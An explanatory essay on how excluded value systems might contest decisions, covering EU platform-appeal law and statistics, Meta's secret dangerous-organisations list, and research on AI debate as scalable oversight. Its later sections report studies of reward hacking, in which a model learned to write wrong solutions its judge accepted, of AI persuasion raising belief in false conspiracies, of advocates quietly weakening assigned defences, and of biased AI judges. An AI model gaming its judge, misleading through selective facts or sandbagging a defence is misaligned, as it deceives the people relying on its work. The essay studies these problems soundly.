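The legal scholar Marco Almada argued in 2019 for "contestability by design". EU data protection law entitles people subject to automated decisions to human intervention, and Almada wanted that intervention to begin while engineers were still developing the system. The reason is partly practical, since an appeal may never reveal that a system confused two people with similar names if the system kept no record of the data it used.

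Kars Alfrink and colleagues later combined the research into a framework of five system features and six development practices. The features include explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. The practices include third-party oversight and development methods that allow for disagreement. They want conflict to improve the whole system, so their framework covers rules and purposes as well as outcomes. However, *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) acknowledges that the framework had not yet been validated and that it gave practitioners little guidance.

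*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. It classifies contestation rights by whether the law sets detailed steps or a general standard, and by whether it gives people only a procedure or also a substantive right to rely on. EU data protection law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions but specifies little about how. American law on credit card bills sets deadlines and defines a billing error, so a customer knows what to show. Decisions to exclude a value system need something like the credit card rules, because a hearing is of little use if any ground can justify exclusion.

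Some newer work defines contestability more narrowly. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) limits it to altering a past decision, and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) also concentrates on reversing decisions. The second paper distinguishes contestation from recourse, in which a person accepts that the decision was correct and asks what to change to get a different one. A bank offers recourse when it tells an applicant that another €5,000 of income would have secured the loan, but this doesn't help if the bank recorded the applicant's income wrongly.

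The distinction between recourse and contestation also applies to outlooks. The Roman verdict "forbidden until amended" offered recourse, since the author could change the offending passages. Contesting the verdict would have meant arguing that the passages were harmless as they stood. Accusers may give an outlook's holders a list of teachings to drop and call this a right to be heard, even though the holders want to dispute the charge.

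The narrow definition is easier to turn into a working procedure, and it matches what many people expect. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) found that most submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics treated contesting a decision as appealing it after it was made. But under this definition, somebody else still sets the rule behind the decision.

### Does the chance to appeal make a decision feel fairer?

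*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on appeals against social media moderation. Participants were given one of several forms of appeal or none, then rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy the automated decision was and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeal designs improved these ratings compared with having no appeal. In their written appeals, many participants went beyond the decision and objected to the system's inconsistency, the use of automation or the goal of moderating content.

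Appeals can still be useful despite this result, because they can correct mistakes without making anybody feel better about the system. The result also hasn't held everywhere. In 2023 Mireia Yurrita and colleagues gave 267 people a loan scenario and found that being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. They found no such effect for human oversight. Facebook users may doubt that the company will listen, as the title of the 2020 paper suggests.

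Henrietta Lyons and colleagues found in 2022 that people preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. In workshops that Vaccaro and colleagues held in 2021, people from communities that had experienced trouble with moderation asked for representation in the system, better communication and more compassion, little of which an appeal form provides.

### Three ways to challenge a removal in Europe

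The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, is the largest working example of a system for contesting platforms' decisions. If a platform removes a user's post, it must send the user a statement of reasons with the facts it relied on, the law or contract term the post broke, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the decision. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone. The user can also go to court or to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator.

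The EU now has eleven out-of-court dispute bodies, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). They are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Their decisions do not bind the platform, which only has to engage with them in good faith.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million internal complaints, 30% of which led platforms to reverse their decisions. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, compiled the very large platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe's more recent *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports that one dispute body received 43,000 disputes in a year.

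| Stage | Period | Complaints or disputes | Platform's decision overturned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal complaints | First two years of the DSA | 165 million | 30% |
| Internal complaints with a reported outcome | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1%, fully or partly |
| Dispute bodies, decided cases | July–December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | October 2025–September 2026 | 43,000 received | 74% of cases in which it could review the content |

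Millions of people got a post or account back after appealing. But the reversal rates don't measure how often moderation as a whole goes wrong, because people choose whether to appeal, as they do with the UN Ombudsperson. The rates also vary widely between platforms. YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of the complaints it ruled on, while the online shop SHEIN did so in 93.5%. SHEIN may make more mistakes, or it may restore products more readily when a seller complains.

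People who want a platform to remove something seem to do worse. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament, cites tests by HateAid, an organisation that supports victims of online abuse. HateAid's internal complaints to platforms succeeded 24% of the time in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025.

An internal complaint can also give users little chance to argue their case. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or provide evidence. On 30 November 2026 it made commitments from Meta, which owns both platforms, binding. Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). If the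 Commission was right, millions of the complaints in the table may have contained no argument.

Appealing carries a risk too. Platforms may suspend people who repeatedly file plainly unfounded complaints, and Maynard counts about 1.65 million such suspensions in six months, nearly all at YouTube. Some limit is necessary at this scale, but each platform decides which complaints against its own decisions are plainly unfounded.

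### When the platform does not answer

The 85.5% in the table probably overstates how often an independent reviewer disagreed with the platform. A dispute body usually needs to see the content, and if the platform doesn't send it, the user can win by default. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that Appeals Centre Europe made more than 7,000 default decisions in its earlier reporting period and reviewed the content in about 3,000 cases. At User Rights, a German dispute body, platforms lost 84.4% of all concluded cases and a lower but still high 72.1% of those that received a substantive legal review.

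Deciding against a platform that does not respond rightly puts the burden of proof on the platform, since it may be the only party that still has the removed post. Appeals Centre Europe requested more than 850 pieces of content from Google and received two. But platforms can ignore the decisions. In the cases User Rights handled, content ended up as it recommended almost 90% of the time at TikTok and about 13% of the time at Meta's platforms. The gap is too large to dismiss, although User Rights helped to write the account that reports these figures and so was partly assessing companies that ignore its own decisions.

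The law differs from the experiment that inspired it. In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec had people play a moderation game in a laboratory and found that the prospect of outside review made platforms decide more accurately. In the game, the reviewer's decision was binding, and users paid a fee that was refunded if they won. The final law made decisions non-binding, and competition between dispute bodies drove the optional user fee to zero. Sullivan and colleagues think free complaints now encourage quantity over quality. They work with an industry partnership of platforms, which have an interest in fewer disputes, but they are right that the laboratory result may not hold under the law.

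Of these changes, the loss of binding force matters more for exclusion. A fee could keep out a poor group with a good case, but a non-binding decision protects no group, because the accuser may ignore it. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, lists the exchange of information and the implementation of decisions among five problem areas.

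### Reasons by the billion

Platforms also send a version of each statement of reasons to a public database, which listed 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, used a language model to code 25 of them, each from a different platform, and checked its coding. In 18, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the compulsory field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another told a developer that a browser extension had requested two named permissions it did not use, which the developer could check and answer.

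None of the 25 statements named a way to challenge the decision. The database has no field for this. The notice sent to the user must include it, but Brandes did not examine those notices. The sample is tiny, but its results agree with earlier research. Kaushal and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, found that Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences to describe the facts behind their decisions. One was "This content was determined to violate terms of use." EU judges rejected a far more specific allegation against Yassin Kadi because it was too vague to answer.

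A sentence like that is true and fills the required field, so software that checks for missing entries will accept it. The law requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", but Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that nobody has set a benchmark for this. The database's categories make the problem worse. One is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which a moderator can nearly always choose truthfully, since nearly everything a platform forbids violates its terms.

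A ground such as "incompatible with the basic principles of the arrangement" would work the same way for value systems. One safeguard would be to ask whether the same explanation could be sent to a different respondent without changing a word. If it could, the decider has named a type of decision without giving a reason for this one. Software can flag text repeated across many statements, but a person still has to read them to judge whether they are specific, and compare them with independent records to see whether they are true.

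Moderators have some excuse for not explaining each decision fully, because they make so many. A body that excludes value systems would presumably make few enough to write out proper reasons for each. A small caseload isn't guaranteed, though, since Florida's officials designated more than 90 groups at one meeting.

### Who has to explain a score

Often one organisation assesses a person and another acts on the assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a case in December 2023, involving the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

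The judges held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the lender could say it did not know how the score worked, the scoring agency could say it had refused nobody a loan, and the applicant would have no one to question. By the same principle, an expert panel or AI system that rates how dangerous an outlook is should have to answer for its rating, even if someone else formally votes on the exclusion.

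In February 2025 the court explained what such an answer must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The judges ruled that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

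Telling a customer that her address lowered her score helps her seek recourse or contest the decision. She can correct a wrong address or object that address is an unfair criterion, but data protection law doesn't give her a general right to have the criterion changed.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role an AI system played in certain harmful decisions, and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and applies even if a human made the final decision. The right was due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) describes as finalised, postponed the main rules for these systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement did not clearly cover the right to an explanation, but people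 may find that right hard to use before the main rules apply.

### Meta's list of dangerous organisations

Meta's policy on dangerous organisations and individuals is the closest thing on a platform to excluding an outlook. Meta keeps a list of terrorist groups, hate groups, criminal organisations and people connected with them, bars them from its platforms, and forbids other users to glorify or support them. It has never published the list, saying that doing so would create legal and security risks and help the groups evade the rules. The news site The Intercept obtained a version in 2021 with more than 4,000 entries.

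The Oversight Board, a body that Meta created and funds through a trust, has repeatedly criticised this secrecy. In one of its first cases, a user criticised Donald Trump's presidency by posting a quotation attributed to Joseph Goebbels. Facebook removed the post because Goebbels was on the list. In January 2021 the Board ordered Facebook to restore it and recommended that the company publish the list or at least give examples. Unless users know who is listed, they can't know when a post needs to make its criticism explicit.

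A case later that year shows that secrecy can hide a mistake from the company too. Instagram removed a post that called for an end to the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, the imprisoned founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which Meta lists as a dangerous organization. After the user appealed to the Board, the company found that a 2017 internal rule allowed people to discuss Öcalan's prison conditions. It had lost track of the rule for three years. Users could not cite the rule because they had never seen it, and Meta may have removed many similar posts in the meantime.

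These users were defending their own posts, and neither appeal could settle whether an organisation belonged on the list, although the listing was what made the posts risky. In 2024 the Board was still asking Meta to explain in more detail how it chose whom to list, to publish how many entries it had added and removed, and to audit the list regularly and remove entries that no longer met the criteria.

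### Reaching the rule

Individual appeals may achieve little against a bad rule. Suppose a rule removes 10,000 harmless posts a month, authors appeal 5% of the removals, and 40% of those appeals succeed. The platform restores 200 posts, leaves 9,800 down, and removes another 10,000 the next month. Its reported reversal rate of 40% looks respectable, but it has restored only 2% of the first month's posts.

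Individual complaints under the DSA do little to change this. According to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, so reviewers mostly check whether the platform applied its rule correctly. Users can argue that a platform neglected their fundamental rights, but winning restores the post without changing the rule. The Act addresses the wider effects of rules mainly through risk assessments, audits and supervision by regulators, in which the people affected play a much smaller part.

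The Oversight Board has occasionally influenced Meta's rules as well as its decisions on single posts. Meta used to remove the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", whenever someone used it for a listed person. The word has several meanings, and Meta said it led to more removals than any other word or phrase. In March 2024 the Board called the blanket ban disproportionate, and Meta later agreed to allow the word unless the post contained other signs of violence. This probably helped far more people than individual appeals could have. But Meta had asked for the opinion and was free to reject it, because only the Board's decisions on single posts are binding.

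Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) propose "speech contestation by design", which would let people challenge the speech norms that AI systems create. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* argues for group rights to contest AI systems. A group could show a pattern that no single user can see, for example that a rule removes one minority's religious vocabulary but not that of neighbouring groups. It would also need access to the decisions, someone entitled to speak for it and a reviewer able to suspend the rule.

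The procedure for excluding value systems could automatically require the decider to stop using a test if reviewers overturned several exclusions that relied on it. The decider would then have to hold a hearing on the test, open to supporters of every value system it had excluded.

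## AI systems as advocates for a challenged value system

An AI system could write a defence in every case, even when there are too many for human defenders. It would cost little and could read an outlook's entire literature before the hearing. It could also take cases that no person wants, because it doesn't face the same risks. A lawyer who defends a hated outlook may lose other clients, and someone in Britain who speaks up for a banned group may be committing a crime.

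One drawback of an AI advocate is that everyone will know it is playing a role, and role-played dissent worked less well than sincere dissent in the experiments with people. Whether AI advocates help a judge decide correctly is more important, and researchers have studied a version of this question since 2018 under the name AI debate.

### How AI debate works

In AI debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems whose work people can no longer check directly. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

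Suppose a judge is deciding where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have known either fact, and only has to follow one line of objections to its end rather than compare everything about the two places.

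The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge might learn, while an opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If Bob insists that a photograph of a cat shows a dog, Alice can point to the cat's green eye. Bob might call it a blade of grass, but this second lie is easier to check, because there should then be more green above or below it.

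Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, while the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar could win through any mistake the judge made. This is a good reason to make accusers commit to a specific charge before the hearing starts.

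### What the complexity argument shows

Irving and colleagues also offer an argument from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them all but can check whether a single number is prime. Alice gives a total for each half of the range. If her overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about one number, which the judge checks.

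In principle, a judge of debates like this can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who just checks a finished answer can settle only problems in NP, which most theorists believe is a much smaller class.

The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge applies a reliable rule at the last step. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, because it doesn't show that people are good enough judges or that training will produce such debaters. For exclusion, the greater difficulty is that the judge must be able to check the last step. A judge can check whether a sentence appears in the 1962 edition of a catechism, but not whether the teaching in it is intolerable. Dividing the second question into smaller ones still leaves a moral judgment in at least one of them.

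### Charges too long to check

A dishonest debater can also split a claim into so many difficult pieces that the opponent can't find the flaw, even though they know there is one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* and note that it arose without prompting in earlier experiments. An accuser could do the same with a 300-step argument that starts from an outlook's scriptures and ends with a prediction of violence.

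In their solution, Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each of them is. Alice must then choose one of his probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that smaller claim. If she can't show that he is wrong anywhere, he wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average without using much more computing power than she does.

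Alice also loses some sound arguments. Suppose a charge rests on ten independent claims, all of which must be true. If each is 95% likely, the charge has a 60% chance of being true (0.95^10). If each is 90% likely, the chance is 35%. A small disagreement about each step therefore turns a probable charge into an improbable one. The protocol guarantees success to an honest prover only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in its original definition of stability.

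This drawback is acceptable when the accuser is the prover, because a delicate charge then fails and the respondent keeps its standing. If the respondent were the prover, a sound but delicate defence would fail in the same way. The choice of roles therefore has much of the same effect as a burden of proof.

### Experiments with known answers

Early experiments with AI debate had mixed results. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also tested tasks with no hidden text, where debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

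*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that came closer to an exclusion hearing because the judges started with strong opinions. Half of the 68 judges accepted mainstream science on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. They assessed factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false", citing published sources. In others, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time.

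Debate improved accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. The single adviser made little difference on average, but when it argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge was still right at the end in only 49% of sessions. A body that hears only from its own investigators risks being misled in the same way. Debate's advantage over the adviser was large for people with mainstream beliefs but not statistically significant for sceptics.

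In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both people and AI systems as judges on little-known scientific topics.

| Study | Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Single adviser | 61% | 60% |
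| Carro and colleagues | People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Carro and colleagues | Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 46% | 65% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

The people in the 2026 debates started below the 50% accuracy that guessing would give, so they had more room to improve than those with a single adviser. The improvement was useful, but they were still wrong 42% of the time after the debates, which is too often to justify a permanent exclusion. The AI judges' results showed no consistent pattern, and Claude's decline could be chance.

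*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may provide part of the explanation. It tested five pairs of AI models on programming problems and visual puzzles, and adding a critic helped the judge in three of them. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but if this holds more widely, one good written critique of every accusation would be a safeguard that takes little effort, as long as the decider has to check it.

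### A charge with no answer key

In all these experiments the researchers knew the right answer, so they could count the judges' mistakes. They couldn't do this for judgments that a value system is intolerable, because nobody has an established right answer to check them against.

Some parts of the charge are factual, such as whether a text is authentic or whether adherents committed a particular crime. AI debate could plausibly help with these. A prediction about what adherents would do with more power is also true or false in principle, but nobody will be able to check it if the exclusion goes ahead. Whether the predicted conduct would be bad enough to justify exclusion is a moral judgment.

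Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone could accept that debate works for questions about cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, since people may hold on to a mistaken moral sentiment. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on the 2026 study, held debates on 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They could measure which side persuaded the AI judge but not whether the judge was right.

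An institution could therefore hold thousands of AI debates about intolerance, get consistent verdicts and have no way to discover that they were wrong. It would do better to use AI debate for the factual parts of a charge and leave the moral part to people who must publish their reasons.

### Persuasion without truth

The largest study of AI persuasion suggests that training an AI advocate to persuade may make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but those claims were less often true. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

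The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. This suggests that an advocate could stick to the truth without becoming much less persuasive, which is somewhat reassuring. But the people talking to these models had no opponent to warn them which claims were false.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false, yet the ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for them and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against them. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. Instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments cut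 the rise to 4.6 points and left the fall almost unchanged.

This instruction would be worth giving to any AI advocate, although it did not remove the problem. The model could still mislead by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, so checking an advocate's claims one by one isn't enough. The other side also has to be able to supply the missing context. Replies seem to work, since a correction straight after the conversation reduced belief to below its starting level.

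Rhetorical style can sway judges even when an opponent argues the other side. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that, among 369 people who judged debates about detective stories, rhetorical style alone moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. Written reasons that address each point of evidence would make this influence easier to notice.

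### An advocate that argues for the other side

Costello and colleagues also compared four newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 argued for the conspiracy theory in 88% to 97% of the conversations in which the researchers asked them to. GPT-5.2 argued for it in 21.4%, refused in 15.6% and argued against it in 62.5%.

This reluctance is probably what the public should want in everyday use. In a hearing, a reluctant advocate could be worse than none, because the record would show that the respondent had a defender. Models seem much more willing to argue for ordinary political positions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots accepted every assignment to argue for immigration or against the minimum wage. If this contrast holds generally, AI advocates will be least reliable for the value systems most likely to face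 exclusion.

A weak defence is harder to detect than an open refusal. In the 2025 debates on moral questions, Carro and colleagues recorded which answer each of four models gave before it was assigned a side. All four were more persuasive when they argued for that answer. If most models give answers hostile to an outlook, a model assigned to defend it will start at a disadvantage, even if nobody has told it to hold back. A reviewer could easily miss this, because another AI rated the arguments models made against their own answers as clearer and more relevant than the arguments they made for them.

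*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the political positions that models express to their training data and the methods developers use to shape their behaviour. It also notes that these positions vary with the role a user assigns the model. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) examines whether the positions match the developers' own. Any bias would matter even if the developer did not intend it. But some developers will have a direct interest in a case, for example when the challenged value system holds that nobody should build advanced AI.

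A developer can also change an AI advocate during a case. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 percentage points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, and they attribute the difference to further training. An update of that size could strengthen or weaken a defence without anyone at the hearing noticing, whereas a human special advocate can complain when officials interfere. The respondent should therefore choose the model, the hearing should use one fixed version throughout, and the advocate's full instructions should be public.

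### Unequal advocates

Irving and colleagues warn that debate needs opponents of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger debater may tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. The difference between models can be large. In the 2025 debates, OpenAI's o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 76% of the time, even after the researchers balanced which side each argued. Accusers with the stronger of two such models could expect to win about three cases in four without having a better argument.

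Accusers could also train a model specifically to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a much larger one by having a second model pick the most promising reply at each turn. A poor respondent could use this method to get a strong advocate, but wealthy accusers could apply it to a better model.

Giving both sides the same model is an easy remedy for part of this, but the contest is still unequal if the format favours one role. When debaters spoke in turn in the 2025 study, the AI judge favoured whoever spoke second. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. The critic helped a weaker AI judge stay accurate during training, whereas without a critic the model learned to write wrong solutions that the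 judge accepted. But when critics had no length limit, they soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured long criticisms.

Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which they admit can leave too little room for an explanation. A similar limit in an exclusion hearing could hurt the defence. An accuser can quote an alarming sentence in 20 words, while the defender may need several pages to explain its original meaning. Both sides should have the same files, computing power and chance to speak last, but the defence may need more space.

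### AI judges with leanings of their own

If AI advocates are cheap, there will be pressure to use AI judges as well. In the 2025 debates, the judge chose the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. Without an answer key, nobody can tell whether it recognised the better answer or already favoured an answer before the debate. Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a substantial part.

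Their 2026 experiments support this suspicion. They gave some AI judges a false general belief about the topic before the debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to only 20%. A judge that already believes an outlook is dangerous may therefore become more certain of this after hearing the defence.

Adding AI judges to a panel helps only if the judges differ from one another. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones (16.5% against 8.6%). In panels of different models, they abandoned right answers less often than wrong ones (11.1% against 27.8%). Similarly, adding more reviewers under Benedict XIV could not correct a doctrine they all shared. Any AI judges in an exclusion case should come from several developers and vote separately, and their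 votes should only advise the people who decide.

### Asking the adherents

An advocate also has to describe the outlook correctly. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tested whether small models could keep to an assigned political persona during an argument. Counter-arguments made them follow the ideology more strictly and produce more extreme content. This would be a serious fault in a defender, because accusers could provoke it into stating a harsher version of the outlook than most followers hold, then quote it as evidence. The paper also describes earlier research on 36 countries, which found that models could distinguish opposing cultural values but did not reliably match the values of the country assigned to them.

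Another AI scored how faithfully the models kept to their characters, so the scores depend on how well that AI understood the ideology. Adherents are better judges. In Caplan's test, they try to pick out an outsider's statement from among their own. The test suits an AI advocate because it is easy to repeat after each correction.

Suppose a religious community shares all its property and obeys a council of elders, and its accusers say that it holds members against their will. Four members and the AI advocate each answer the same questions, including why members obey the elders and what happens to someone who leaves. An editor rewrites all five sets of answers in the same plain style, so that the prose doesn't reveal which set is the AI's. Forty other members read the sets in random order, and each picks the one they think an outsider wrote.

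If everyone guessed, about 8 of the 40 would be right. Guessing would produce 13 or more correct picks only about 4% of the time, so the organisers decide in advance that the AI fails if 13 or more members identify it. Twelve do, so it passes.

The total doesn't show that the AI failed to convince most of the stricter readers. Thirty of the readers belong to a moderate branch and ten to a strict one. Only 5 of the 30 moderates spotted the AI, which is no better than guessing, but 7 of the 10 strict members did, which would happen by luck less than one time in a thousand. When the organisers ask what gave it away, the strict members point to a sentence saying that anyone may leave with their share of the property, because in their branch people who leave get nothing. The AI described the moderate version of the outlook, and so got the strict version wrong on the point the accusers raised.

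The organisers should therefore set a pass mark for each branch as well as for the whole group. The advocate can then revise its account and test it on new readers, or present both versions.

Members might try to fail every advocate to delay the hearing, but since they don't know which answers are the AI's, they would risk rejecting statements from fellow members. The test gives less protection against flattery, because members may all prefer an account that leaves out something ugly. Accusers should be free to challenge that account with the community's texts and testimony from former members.

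Passing the test shows that an AI can state the outlook, but not that the AI will defend that outlook with any energy. The organisers could check this with mock cases that keep the evidence the same and change only the name of the group. A Benedictine monastery would be a good comparison, since monks also share their property and obey a superior. If the AI concedes nine of twenty points when it defends the community and three of twenty when it defends the monastery, the community needs a different advocate.

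## How much proof to demand before excluding

Even after hearing a good defence of an outlook, a decider will usually have some doubt about whether it is intolerable. Legal scholars have a simple rule that bases the standard of proof on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Weighing the two mistakes

The American law professor John Kaplan proposed the rule for juries in 1968, and *The Uncertainty of Proof* derives it from the expected cost of each verdict. The same steps work for exclusion. Let p be the probability that the outlook is intolerable, W the cost of a wrongful exclusion and A the cost of a wrongful admission. Excluding the outlook is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)W. Admitting it has an expected cost of pA. The decider should exclude only if admission has the higher expected cost:

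pA > (1 − p)W, which rearranges to p > W/(W + A).

Suppose a wrongful exclusion is nine times as bad as a wrongful admission, so that W = 9 and A = 1. The threshold is 9/10, or 0.90. If a decider is 80% sure that an outlook should be excluded, the expected harm is 1.8 from excluding it (0.2 × 9) and 0.8 from admitting it (0.8 × 1), so the decider should admit it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of W to A. William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 0.91.

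Correct decisions can have bad effects too. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, cites several proposals that all treat a wrongful conviction as ten times worse than a wrongful acquittal. Their thresholds range from 55% to 95% because they value correct verdicts differently. W should therefore measure how much worse a wrongful exclusion is than a rightful admission, and A how much worse a wrongful admission is than a rightful exclusion. Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, points out that Kaplan's own symbols stood for such differences.

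Even a justified exclusion hurts an outlook's harmless followers. If it does 0.4 units of harm and a wrongful admission does 1, the exclusion prevents only 0.6 units on balance, and the threshold of proof rises from 0.90 to about 0.94.

The ratio of wrongful admissions to wrongful exclusions depends on the threshold, how many harmless outlooks face accusations and how good the evidence is. A threshold of 0.90 therefore does not guarantee nine wrongful admissions for every wrongful exclusion. If accusers brought cases only against harmless outlooks, every mistake would be a wrongful exclusion, whatever the threshold.

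### Permanent and reviewable exclusion

A wrongful exclusion does less harm if later review can correct it. If review would undo 70% of the harm, W falls from 9 to 2.7 and the threshold falls from 0.9 to 2.7/3.7, or about 0.73. A decider who is 80% sure could then exclude an outlook if the exclusion were subject to review, but not permanently.

The U.S. Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), a case about a New York couple who had lost all rights to their three eldest children. New York required no more proof for this than for an ordinary claim for money. The Court demanded at least "clear and convincing evidence", a standard between the usual civil and criminal ones, partly because of "the permanency of the threatened loss".

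In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a woman in a persistent vegetative state whose parents wanted doctors to stop feeding her. The Court allowed Missouri to demand clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted this. New evidence or a medical advance might still correct a mistaken decision to keep her alive, but nothing could correct a mistaken decision to let her die.

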